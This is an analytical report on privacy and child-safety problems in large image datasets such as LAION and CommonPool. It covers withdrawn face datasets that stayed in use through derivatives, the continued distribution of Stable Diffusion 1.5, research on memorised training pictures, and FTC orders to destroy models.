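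The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for résumés in other languages, text that the software misread or people without a public profile. Counting all 805 documents that looked real would raise the estimate to about 805,000, although some of the 805 may have been convincing samples of invented people. Around 14,000 more entries had captions with résumé-related words, too many for the team to check. The true number of real people's résumés is therefore probably well above 136,000.

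An auditor who finds nothing can also calculate a limit. If a share *p* of the dataset shows something, the probability that *n* random entries all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

upper limit = 3 / *n*

If a search of 10,000 random pictures found no passports, they could therefore still make up as much as 0.03% of CommonPool, or about 3.8 million pictures. Even if a kind of picture never appeared in the sample of 12.8 million, the full dataset could contain up to about 3,000 of them, assuming the search would have recognised every one. A small sample can show that something is common, but it is poor evidence that a dataset contains none of it.

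### The faces that the blurring tool missed

To protect people, CommonPool's curators made their download program blur faces by default, using boxes that a face detector had drawn in advance. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the detector on 3,293 random pictures. It found every face in 90.53% of the pictures with visible faces (its recall), and 75.87% of its detections were right (its precision). A commercial detector from Amazon did better, with 93.75% recall and 86.09% precision. The curators considered recall more important, since blurring something that isn't a face doesn't harm anyone's privacy.

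A detector with 90% recall can still miss many faces in a large dataset. The published figures, including the detector's overall accuracy of 93.87%, imply that about 530 of the test pictures had visible faces and that the detector failed on about 50 of them. By the formula above, the curators' own test, with 50 failures in 3,293 pictures, had already pointed to roughly 190 million pictures with unblurred faces in CommonPool, with an interval from 140 to 250 million.

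Hong and colleagues also ran Amazon's detector on 100,000 random pictures. It flagged faces in 1,445 where CommonPool's detector had found none. The researchers looked at all of these and found that 854 contained a real human face, 357 showed drawings and 234 were mistakes. Scaled up to the full dataset, the 854 pictures with real faces give an estimate of about 109 million, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. This is lower than the figure implied by the curators' test because it leaves out pictures in which CommonPool's detector found some faces but missed others, as well as any faces that both detectors missed.

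The total overstates how many people a stranger could recognise, because most of the missed faces were small, covering less than 400 pixels (about 20 by 20). But 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13, which implies about 6 million such pictures of children in the full dataset. The missed faces also tended to be darker and look younger than those the tool found. The team notes that this may be related to known biases in face detection, but its measurements of age and brightness are too rough to prove it.

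Users can also switch the blurring off. The table includes the face boxes, so someone could use them to extract the faces and build a collection. Gadre and colleagues found that blurring hardly affected the accuracy of models trained on the pictures, much as ImageNet's team had found, but they warn that it may matter more for models that generate faces.

Blurring leaves the rest of the entry unchanged, including the data that cameras store in the image file. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location tag. Hong and colleagues re-read the tags of 5,000 of them, and 28.6% contained an exact latitude and longitude. At that rate, about 29 million pictures in CommonPool would reveal where someone took them. Roughly 6% of the pictures with exact coordinates also had a full name in the file.

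### What classifiers find and what they miss

Some private pictures are so rare that a random sample would almost never include one. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasounds, which parents often share and which can show the mother's name, the hospital and the date. The team trained a classifier on the CLIP embeddings that LAION had published and ran it on all 400 million entries. It flagged 1,364 pictures, of which 833 remained after the team removed duplicates and checked the rest by hand.

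That is about one picture in 500,000. A random sample of 10,000 would have had a 2% chance of including one of them, so the classifier was the better method here. Some of the 833 pictures are advertisements for ultrasound machines rather than private scans. "Stock" was also among the most frequent caption words in two of the largest groups, which suggests that many of the expectant parents were models. Software found names, places, dates or phone numbers in 191 pictures, some of them baby shower invitations with an address. This count is also rough, because the software found only 35% of the names in a hand check of 200 pictures.

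It is harder to judge how many ultrasounds the classifier missed. On the team's test set, it missed 4% of ultrasounds and wrongly flagged 1.4% of other pictures. At the latter rate, it would have wrongly flagged over 5 million pictures in LAION-400M, but it flagged only 1,364 in all. The team had filled the test set with difficult cases, such as scans of other organs, so neither rate necessarily holds for ordinary web pictures. The researchers also inspected 1,872 borderline pictures from a batch of a million and found no missed ultrasounds. But at the rate they had found, a million pictures would contain only about two ultrasounds, so this check could not have revealed much.

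Classifiers do worse with children than with ultrasounds, because pictures of children vary more. For *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), Kireev, Meier and colleagues had two people label 10,000 web pictures of people. They found children in 1,675 and agreed on all but 63. Amazon's age estimator recognised 64.1% of the pictures with children, and a language model that read only the captions recognised 45.9%. Together they recognised 75.3%, but wrongly flagged 8.2% of the pictures without children. Amazon's estimator missed children who had turned away or whose faces were hidden, and many captions did not mention a child.

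A developer who used this combination to remove pictures of children from a training set would miss about a quarter of them. The share missed could be larger in LAION's data, because the test pictures came from a Google dataset with much cleaner captions. People are better at noticing a child from behind, and they can also see when a harmless picture and an ordinary caption together would let a stranger work out which preschool a boy attends.

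Hash matching can find one known image among billions, but it would not have found Lapine's photographs or any of the résumés. Inspecting images by hand intrudes on the people in them. Hong and colleagues had to read strangers' résumés and look those people up online to count them. They kept the images on a secure server and changed details in the examples they published. Their university's ethics board did not consider the work human-subjects research, because the data came from the web.

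### Opting out, and what CommonPool's curators did

LAION accepts removal requests by email. Spawning, a group of artists, built a search tool called Have I Been Trained to help people find their own pictures. Hugging Face has connected Spawning's service to the pages where it distributes CommonPool.

These tools help people like Lapine, who suspect that they are in a dataset and know what to look for, but the boys in Perth could not have used them. A person also has to find every copy, since the same picture often appears on several websites. Strangers can also use a good search tool to collect pictures of someone else. LAION's own search site is no longer online, but its code is still publicly available.

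Website owners can also opt out by tagging pictures to keep crawlers away, but this is cumbersome because they have to tag every picture on the site. About 51,000 links in Hong and colleagues' sample failed because of such tags. CommonPool's download program still requests the whole file when a picture is tagged, so the owner pays for the traffic anyway. Other owners have closed their sites. One website that supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool, or some 50 million pictures, now requires visitors to log in. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether it required a login when the curators collected the data.

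Organisations also find removal requests hard to handle. *A Framework for Ethical Data Removal from Language Resources* (Luger, Mosquera-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) sets out one procedure for deciding when to remove data and another for people or communities to request removal. Two of its four authors work at Common Crawl. A removal there would keep a picture out of every dataset built from later crawls, but people would still need to know that there was something to remove.

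CommonPool's curators wrote in their datasheet that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive information. They say they intended it for academic research, but they released the table under a licence that allows commercial use. Hong and colleagues report no reply from the curators and no correction to the dataset. Oh and colleagues were still downloading pictures from DataComp's links in the spring of 2026.

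## What citation records show after a withdrawal

Duke University said it had no way of knowing how people had used DukeMTMC. Published papers show some of this use, because researchers usually name the data they work with. Peng and colleagues analysed 946 papers that cited face datasets and found that researchers were still using DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M in 2020, the year after their owners withdrew them.

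### How Peng and colleagues counted

The team started from 54 datasets of faces and people, each with at least 100 citations, and chose three. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were the most cited of those their owners had withdrawn. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), was still available. It is an older and much more widely cited collection of news photographs.

The team used Semantic Scholar to find the papers that cited each dataset. But many researchers use a derivative of a dataset and cite only the paper that introduced the derivative. The team therefore used software to extract passages that mentioned the datasets, read them to identify derivatives, and added every paper that cited one of the popular derivatives. Of the 142 papers in the final sample that used DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version of DukeMTMC, 63 cited only the derivative's paper.

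By December 2020 the lists held 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for LFW. The team sampled 20% of each list, up to a maximum of 400 papers, in proportion to the number published each year. Kenny Peng then recorded which dataset or derivative, if any, each sampled paper had used. He could not tell in 42 cases, including seven papers that mentioned a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M without saying which one. He coded the papers alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed.

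The paper's summary lists 179 papers using MS-Celeb-1M's data and 114 using DukeMTMC's. These totals are almost certainly swapped, since the detailed results list 142 uses of DukeMTMC-ReID alone. If so, about 65% of the papers on the DukeMTMC list used the data, compared with 41% for MS-Celeb-1M.

The detailed results for 2020 do not have this problem:

| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
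|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derivative datasets | 17 | 72 |
| Pre-trained models | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

The sample was a fifth of each list, so these totals imply about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in that year's papers. Allowing for sampling error, the first figure could be from about 200 to 340 and the second from about 280 to 450. Both estimates are probably too low, because Semantic Scholar doesn't index every paper and the team must have missed some derivatives.

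*Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier post by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, counted at least 135 papers that used Duke's recordings and came out after the takedown. At least 116 of them relied on derivatives. Some appeared at CVPR and AAAI, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, so reviewers had evidently accepted the data.

Not all of these researchers ignored a withdrawal. Some had probably started work before April 2019 or already had a paper under review, and others may never have heard about it.

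### Runaway data

Both datasets remained easy to get. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reports that someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, less than two months after Microsoft removed it. Peng and colleagues also found it on the Internet Archive, and found four cleaned versions that anyone could download. They found no copy of Duke's original recordings, but the two most popular derivatives, made up of images cropped from those recordings, were still online. They call data that has spread beyond its owner's control "runaway data".

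The team identified 41 derivatives: 14 of MS-Celeb-1M, 7 of DukeMTMC and 20 of LFW. It sorted them into four overlapping types, so the counts below add up to more than 41.

| Type of derivative | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to a new use | 21 | DukeMTMC-ReID, for finding the same pedestrian in different cameras' footage |
| Pre-trained model | 6 | ArcFace, a face recognition network trained on MS-Celeb-1M |
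| New labels | 7 | Labels for gender, race or "attractiveness" |
| Cleaned, cropped or aligned | 10 | MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M |

Derivatives often suit researchers better than the original. MS-Celeb-1M contained mislabelled pictures, so anyone training a model on it had reason to prefer a cleaned copy. Derivatives can also be easy to make. A program could produce DukeMTMC-ReID by cropping the pedestrians automatically, using the Duke team's existing annotations. By 2020 hardly anyone in the sample was using the original DukeMTMC, the only version that Duke had taken down.

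Microsoft left only filler text on its page for the dataset, and both licences disappeared along with the official websites. Microsoft's licence had prohibited sharing the dataset or anything derived from it, but Peng and colleagues could find the licence text only in an archived copy from 2017.

They also found five requests for the datasets on Reddit, all made after the withdrawals. One came from a student whose thesis depended on data like DukeMTMC and who knew only that it had become unavailable. The writers of two other requests mentioned or linked to reports on the privacy investigations.

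Luccioni and colleagues compared six datasets that their owners had withdrawn or altered. Five were MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, MegaFace, Tiny Images and ImageNet. The sixth, HRT Transgender, was a set of links to YouTube videos whose makers had not consented. Like MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, it was removed from its website with no explanation there. Of the six teams, only the Tiny Images team asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies, as LAION later did.

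Luccioni and colleagues assume that most researchers who use withdrawn data do so because they don't know it was withdrawn. That is plausible for MS-Celeb-1M but less convincing for Tiny Images, which they report researchers also kept using despite a clear notice. Neither team measured whether use fell faster after a clear notice than after a silent removal, so it's uncertain how much difference a notice makes.

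### Models, licences and commercial use

Nearly half of the 2020 uses of MS-Celeb-1M came through pre-trained models, which people can run or adapt without having the photographs. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories of such models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 20 still offered a model when the team checked. Only 3 of the 21 kept Microsoft's restriction to non-commercial research.

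Nine of the others had standard open-source licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. The paper's summary describes all 18 as released under commercial licences. This overstates the finding, because a repository without a licence gives no explicit permission for commercial use.

Makers of derivative datasets kept the restriction more often. All four DukeMTMC derivatives that the team checked had it, as did four of the seven from MS-Celeb-1M. Duke's licence let people share derivatives on the same terms, while Microsoft's did not let them share derivatives at all, so anyone who published a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M had already broken Microsoft's terms. The numbers are small, but people may be less willing to pass on a licence's conditions when they have already broken that licence.

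The team also found 14 online discussions about using models commercially when their training data was for non-commercial use only. Most were about ImageNet. One participant wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't apply to trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework that includes models trained on ImageNet, said its lawyers thought commercial use might be acceptable but could give no official answer. Peng and colleagues rightly call this evidence anecdotal. It shows that some developers thought the practice was normal, but not how many companies did it.

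Commercial use is the largest gap in the citation evidence. A company that downloads a model from GitHub and builds it into a product has no reason to publish a paper, and outsiders can rarely tell what data the developers used. The same is true of police forces and intelligence agencies, and Duke's ban on commercial use did not cover governments.

LFW offers rare evidence of commercial use because its website listed test results. Only 3 of the 38 results added before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. Companies could advertise a good test score, but they had no such incentive to disclose what they had trained their systems on.

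Searches of code repositories can find some uses that papers miss, but the results depend heavily on the search terms. For *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023) searched GitHub in December 2022 and found only four machine learning systems that used MS-Celeb-1M. Comparing this with the 21 repositories that Peng's team had found, they concluded that the use of withdrawn datasets was declining.

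The two counts are not comparable. Chen and colleagues searched Google for the dataset's name and the word "GitHub". Peng and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of six kinds of model, including ArcFace and FaceNet, and followed links from research papers. A programmer who shares a FaceNet model may never mention MS-Celeb-1M in the repository's title or description, so a search for the dataset's name could easily miss the repository. Use may have declined between the two studies, but a fair test would have required checking the same 21 repositories again.

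Chen and colleagues also surveyed 263 popular computer vision repositories and found that only 116 stated which datasets they used. Six of those 116 used a withdrawn dataset. The survey does not show which datasets the other 147 used.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

A part of a dataset can also stay in use after its owner withdraws the whole. Researchers drew CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from Tiny Images about a decade before its withdrawal. Each has 60,000 pictures; CIFAR-10 sorts them into ten classes of animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. Researchers use both as standard benchmarks for comparing methods. Luccioni and colleagues list both as still active after the withdrawal, and CIFAR was among the five most used datasets in Chen and colleagues' survey.

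*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the Tiny Images page from Papers with Code, a website that catalogued datasets and results. The page has a warning at the top that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used". The same website had a leaderboard for CIFAR-10 results.

There are good reasons to treat CIFAR-10 differently from its source. Its ten labels are harmless, and one person could check every picture in about 17 hours, at one second each. The argument is weaker for CIFAR-100, which includes classes for babies, boys, girls, men and women. Nobody asked those people for permission, although few are likely to be recognisable at 32 by 32 pixels.

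It was unclear whether the reasons for withdrawing Tiny Images extended to derivatives such as CIFAR, so researchers had to judge for themselves. They also had a practical reason to keep using CIFAR. To show that a new method is better than an older one, a researcher needs to test both on the same pictures, and thousands of older results are on CIFAR. Longjohn and colleagues observe that researchers tend by default to choose the datasets that earlier papers used.

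### Face recognition research in 2026

Researchers were still training face recognition systems on MS-Celeb-1M's pictures in 2026, too long after its withdrawal for publishing delays to be the explanation. In October, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) reported in *Different Defects, Different Effects* that they had trained at least 22 networks on versions of MS1MV3, a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M. MS1MV3 has 5,179,510 pictures under 93,431 identities, so it probably still includes most of the 100,000 people whose pictures Microsoft distributed. Peng and colleagues had listed it in 2021, under the name MS1M-RetinaFace, among the derivatives that anyone could still download.

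Dias and colleagues audited the dataset for technical defects: near-duplicate pictures, people split between two labels, badly cropped faces, pictures with several faces, and drawings or statues. Removing near-duplicates let a network reach the original accuracy in about 24% fewer training steps. They did not consider whether the people pictured had consented, and the paper's main text does not mention Microsoft's withdrawal. They plan to release the file lists for their versions of the dataset, which would add to its derivatives.

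A month later, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, used MS1MV3 as a test set, along with a public model trained on it. They write in their ethics statement that all the datasets they used are public and, to their knowledge, "have not been withdrawn". MS1MV3 is a cleaned copy of a dataset that Microsoft withdrew, so this is true only in the narrow sense that nobody withdrew the copy itself.

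Their results are also an argument against destroying every copy. Dai and colleagues tested a model trained on WebFace42M, a newer dataset of 42 million faces. Many of the people in MS1MV3 are also in WebFace42M, so the model had already been trained on them and did unusually well. The team set the model to accept only one in a million comparisons between different people as a match. At that setting, removing the shared people from the test made the model about 14 times as likely to reject two pictures of the same person. The exact factor is uncertain, but removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. The team needed the faces from both datasets to show that the earlier accuracy figures were misleading.

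WebFace42M has since become unavailable from its official source as well, so other researchers can no longer get it there to check the results. The team downloaded it in December 2024, but by June 2025 the download page had stopped working, and the site's address now leads to a domain registrar's holding page.

The overlap also limits what any single withdrawal can do for the people pictured. Part of WebFace42M's list of names came from MS-Celeb-1M, and Dai and colleagues' software flagged 88.6% of the identities in MS1MV3 as present in the newer dataset. Some of these matches may be wrong, but most people in Microsoft's dataset probably ended up in WebFace42M too, whatever happened to Microsoft's own copy.

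Conferences can refuse papers that use withdrawn data. Peng and colleagues noted in 2021 that some, including NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, already had ethics guidelines on the use of datasets. But a rule that covers only withdrawn datasets, and not their derivatives, would allow papers that use MS1MV3, and researchers could declare in good faith that they had complied. Dai and colleagues list the paper by Dias's team as accepted for the 2027 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision, nearly eight years after Microsoft removed the original dataset.

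Reviewers would also need to know which data a paper used. Peng and colleagues checked 60 papers that used one of the three datasets they studied or a derivative, and only six gave a web address for the data. None of the 38 datasets in their analysis had a permanent identifier of the kind that journals assign to articles. A reviewer would therefore have to know that MS1MV3, MS1M-RetinaFace and MS-Celeb-1M contain pictures of the same people.

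### Comparison with retracted papers

Journals have retracted papers for much longer than researchers have withdrawn datasets, and they keep better records. Articles usually have permanent identifiers, and the public Retraction Watch database lists retractions with the reasons for them. Yet retracted papers still circulate, including in the data used to train language models.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models. It matched papers by title and year and estimated that about 12,200, or roughly one in three, were present. In health and biology, the share was nearly half. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

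The matching first failed a test that Gracia had set in advance, with 25 of 30 matches correct. He then had an AI model check 150 new matches, with no human review. It classified 145 as correct, and he adjusted his estimate accordingly. The estimate is probably sound as a rough figure, since modest matching errors would not change the finding that the collection contained thousands of retracted papers.

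In a separate random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that other authors had cited 53% of them at least a year after the retraction. The median number of late citations was one, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. An author may also cite a retracted paper as an example of bad research, without relying on its results. Gracia tried to measure how many citing authors relied on the results, but the attempt failed its quality check. Peng and colleagues' figures are more direct evidence of reliance, because they exclude papers that cited a dataset without using it.

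OpenAlex, the index of research papers that Gracia used to count citations, marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted. This information was public and easy for software to read, but the citing authors either did not see it or cited the papers anyway. Dataset users had less information. Luccioni and colleagues found no central directory of withdrawn datasets, and such a directory would also have to list derivatives to help a researcher who looked up MS1MV3.

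## What happened to models already trained on the data

When LAION took its datasets offline in December 2023, developers had already trained several well-known image generators on them. A trained model runs without its training images, so these models kept working. One of the most popular, Stable Diffusion 1.5, stayed on its official page for another eight months, and copies uploaded by others were still online in August 2026.

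### Which models used LAION's data

Stable Diffusion's training is the best documented, because its developers published a model card, a short document that describes how they trained it. They first trained it for 237,000 steps on the English part of LAION-5B, then on subsets of high-resolution and attractive pictures. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 both continue from version 1.2, so they share these early stages.

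The model card also allows a rough estimate of how many illegal images the developers used. Each training step used 2,048 images, so the first stage used about 485 million, a fifth of the English part. Outside experts had confirmed for Thiel that 1,008 entries were known or likely CSAM. If those entries were distributed like the rest of the dataset, about 400 were in the English part and about 80 were used in the first stage. The true number could be several times higher or lower, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

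*Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an opinion article in IEEE Spectrum, makes the same claim about every model trained on LAION-5B. That is too broad, since some developers used only small or heavily filtered parts of the dataset.

Saharia, Chan and colleagues at Google trained the image generator Imagen on about 460 million of the company's own picture-text pairs and on LAION-400M, as they disclosed in their 2022 paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. Hong and colleagues list Imagen among the models trained on LAION-5B, but Google's paper names the earlier LAION-400M.

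The evidence is thinner for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Hong and colleagues write that the company discloses training on part of LAION-5B, and ABC News also calls LAION a source for it. Artists who sued several companies over copyright make a similar allegation in their *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which has a section on LAION as the source of the training data and discusses products from Stability AI, Runway and Midjourney. None of this shows which pictures Midjourney used, which versions it trained on them, or what filtering it did first.

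| Model | LAION data | Evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | English part of LAION-5B, then smaller subsets | Developers' model cards | Anyone can download copies |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | LAION-5B, filtered for sexual content | Stability AI's model card | Unofficial copies |
| OpenCLIP, a family of open versions of CLIP | LAION-400M or parts of LAION-5B | Developers' papers and model cards | Anyone can download them |
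| Imagen (2022) | LAION-400M | Google's paper | Google never released it |
| Midjourney | Part of LAION-5B, not specified | Second-hand reports and an allegation in court | Paid service |

Many companies publish nothing about their training data. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any commercial model uses CommonPool, although several people asking for technical help with the dataset said they were downloading it for a company. An outsider can try to make a closed model reproduce a known picture. If the model does, the developer almost certainly trained on that picture, but may have found it in another dataset or on the web. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the picture wasn't used, because models reproduce only a tiny share of their training pictures.

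### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after the Stanford report

Thiel advised platforms to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures. Fortune quotes him as saying that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", especially versions that people often use to make abusive images. His example was Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI pornography, which he thought did too little to prevent images of children. He did not ask for the removal of every model trained on LAION-5B.

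He had a good reason to concentrate on safeguards. A model that has learned to draw naked adults and clothed children can combine the two without having been trained on abuse images. The Stanford report, as quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse*, concludes that the illegal pictures in the training data did not necessarily change the output drastically beyond this ability, but "likely" had some influence. Nobody has measured how much, because the obvious experiment would be illegal.

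For eight months the advice had little effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to IEEE Spectrum, Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, counted more than 6 million downloads of the model from Hugging Face in one month of 2024, making it the most popular image generator there. Asked for the article why Hugging Face still hosted the model, a spokesperson did not answer directly, but said the company did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use a safer version. Civitai replied that it had no knowledge of the model's training data and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

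Runway, the New York company that had released version 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its repaired dataset. According to ABC News, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still public. His question may well have prompted the removal, but Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of research models that it had not actively maintained. Microsoft had likewise given a reason unrelated to the criticism when it withdrew MS-Celeb-1M.

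According to IEEE Spectrum, Stability AI paid for the computing power to train the model, but the company told the article's writers that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. Neither of the two companies that helped make the model accepted responsibility for what happened to it.

Within about a week of the removal, someone re-uploaded the same files to Hugging Face under a new account. That account's page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, describes its contents as "legacy deprecated" models, and in November 2025 its counter showed 2.36 million downloads. The site's counters normally cover the previous month and include automatic downloads by software, so the figure is not a count of people. It is still more than a third of the figure from before the removal, even though the model was by then three years old.

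There are other copies too. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is labeled an archival re-upload, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes another mirror, still online in August 2026, of the page Runway deleted. In aki0327's thread on the site's forum, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, one user directed another who could not download the original to the copy "with the same content". Civitai still had the model and hundreds of derivatives when IEEE Spectrum published its article.

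Version 1.4 had gone through the same early training, so a removal based on training data should have covered it too. In September 2026 the Old Models Foundation, an online archive of historic image generators, was still running version 1.4 for anyone who signed in. The archive also had a tool based on version 1.5 and a model trained on LAION-400M. An archived copy raises the same question about training data as any other copy, though there is a fair case for preserving a program that changed how people make pictures.

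### Retraining after an audit

No developer is known to have cited a data audit as the reason for recalling or retraining a released model. The nearest case is Imagen, which Google withheld from the start. Saharia and colleagues cited the 2021 audit of LAION-400M by Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, wrote that the dataset was known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and decided not to release the model without further safeguards. Because the audit was published before any release, Google could act on it without having to recall a model. By contrast, people had been downloading Stable Diffusion for sixteen months by the time Stanford published its findings.

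Stability AI had already trained a more filtered model before Stanford's audit. For Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, it removed every picture that LAION's classifier rated at least 10% likely to be unsafe. The company said it wanted to limit the model's ability to generate CSAM, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). However, the model processed users' prompts with an OpenCLIP model that LAION had trained on data without this filter.

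Many users hated the new version, and one called the change "censorship". Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1, having raised the filter's limit from 10% to 98% for the last part of the training. The company explained that the strict filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people.

Michigan Public cites research from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and other institutions which found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. People also frequently used a later Stability AI model for sexual images, which made up a higher share of its output. The safety filter may have driven users away from version 2, but that version also made it harder to imitate named artists, which annoyed people who had no interest in pornography. Popularity alone is therefore not enough to determine how much the filter mattered.

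Stability AI says it used filtered data for its later models too. Its Hugging Face pages for Stable Diffusion 2, the version with the strictest filter, have since stopped working for unclear reasons, and users have turned to unofficial copies. The lightly filtered version 1.5, however, is easy to find.

### Pictures that a model has memorised

Deleting a picture from a dataset matters more if a model can still produce it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion and Imagen could reproduce pictures from their training data. Both are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step.

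The team first searched the 160 million pictures in Stable Diffusion's later training data for near-duplicates and selected the 350,000 with the most copies. They gave the model each picture's caption 500 times, starting from different noise each time, which produced 175 million images. A model generating new pictures should produce a different one each time. If at least ten of the 500 images were nearly identical, the team suspected that the model was reproducing a memorised picture and compared the output with the original.

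They counted a match if the distance between the two pictures was at most 0.15:

distance = √( Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² / *d* )

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the values of the same point in each picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *d* is the number of values. A distance of 0.15 means the pictures typically differ by 15% of the full range from dark to bright. The definition is strict, so a copy that the model has shifted sideways or mirrored would fail even though anyone could recognise it.

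By this measure the team recovered 94 pictures. Checking the 1,000 most suspicious results by eye raised the total to 109. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the recovered pictures, and most of the rest were products, logos and posters.

Ninety-four out of 350,000 is about one in 3,700. The rate for ordinary pictures is probably far lower, because the team had chosen the most duplicated ones. The total number of memorised pictures may still be higher than 109, since nobody tried the other 159 million captions. This attack requires the right caption, but Hong and colleagues mention later work in which researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion until it reproduced training pictures without one.

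Duplicates matter because each copy gives the model another chance to learn the same picture. Most of the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of removing duplicates on CIFAR-10, the small dataset drawn from Tiny Images. They recovered 1,280 training pictures from models trained on the original version and 986, or 23% fewer, from a model trained after they had removed near-duplicates.

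A model can also memorise a picture that appears only once in its training data. The team tried to extract the 500 most unusual pictures in Imagen's training data and recovered three, none of which had a duplicate. The same test on 10,000 unusual pictures recovered none from Stable Diffusion. Imagen was the better model, so a more capable generator may memorise more.

The Stanford report raised particular concern about repeated copies of abuse images in LAION-5B, which could teach a model to reproduce specific victims. In the one segment with public counts, some images appeared up to eight times. That is well below 100, though copies elsewhere in the dataset could raise the total. Researchers cannot use Carlini's method to test whether models reproduce these images, because running it with their captions would mean trying to generate CSAM.

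### Checking hosted models without generating anything

Platforms have the same legal problem with the models their users upload. Many of these are adaptors, small files that specialise a model such as Stable Diffusion in a style, a person or a type of content. Some offenders train adaptors on abuse images. Civitai reports hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in one month, and it relies on users and outside organisations to notify it of harmful ones.

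In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) developed a way to screen adaptors without producing an image. They attach the adaptor to its model, feed in random noise with no prompt, and record the numbers inside the model as it processes the noise, stopping before these become an image. A classifier then compares the averages of these numbers with those from adaptors whose training is known. The child-safety organisation Thorn took part, and only authorised organisations held the abuse-related data.

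The classifier recognised every adaptor specialised in CSAM: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for a later version called SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1, a newer model from another company. Because these samples are small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4% for FLUX.1.

False alarms would be the larger problem for a platform. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless adaptors for the two Stable Diffusion models, but 4.21% for FLUX.1. At that rate, 100,000 harmless uploads would produce about 4,200 alerts, which reviewers could not check by generating pictures. The team presents the results as evidence that the groups can be separated, not as proof of near-perfect detection in practice.

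The method looks for adaptors trained directly on abuse images. It is not designed to catch harmful combinations of adaptors, and it cannot determine whether the original Stable Diffusion was trained on illegal pictures in 2022. But it would let a platform check uploads before publishing them, which Civitai could not do when it told IEEE Spectrum that it was waiting for evidence of misuse.

### Orders to destroy a model

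Runway removed its model voluntarily, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has forced other companies to destroy theirs. Its first such order involving face recognition was against Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs.

In January 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. It also alleged that the company had trained software for business customers on millions of faces from users' photos, combined with faces from public datasets. Everalbum settled, and the order became final that May. It required the company to delete the photos from closed accounts, face data it had taken without consent, and every model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos.

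Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a model trained without those photographs, so it could stay in business. The FTC's case rested on what the company had told its users. The people in the public datasets were not its users, and the order gave them no rights, although it also required Everalbum to delete the models trained on their faces.

Later orders followed the same pattern:

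| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| WW International (2022) | Its weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms built with it |
| Ring (2023) | Staff viewed customers' home videos, and the company trained software on them without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
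| Rite Aid (2023) | Its shops used unreliable face recognition that falsely accused customers | The images and any models derived from them |

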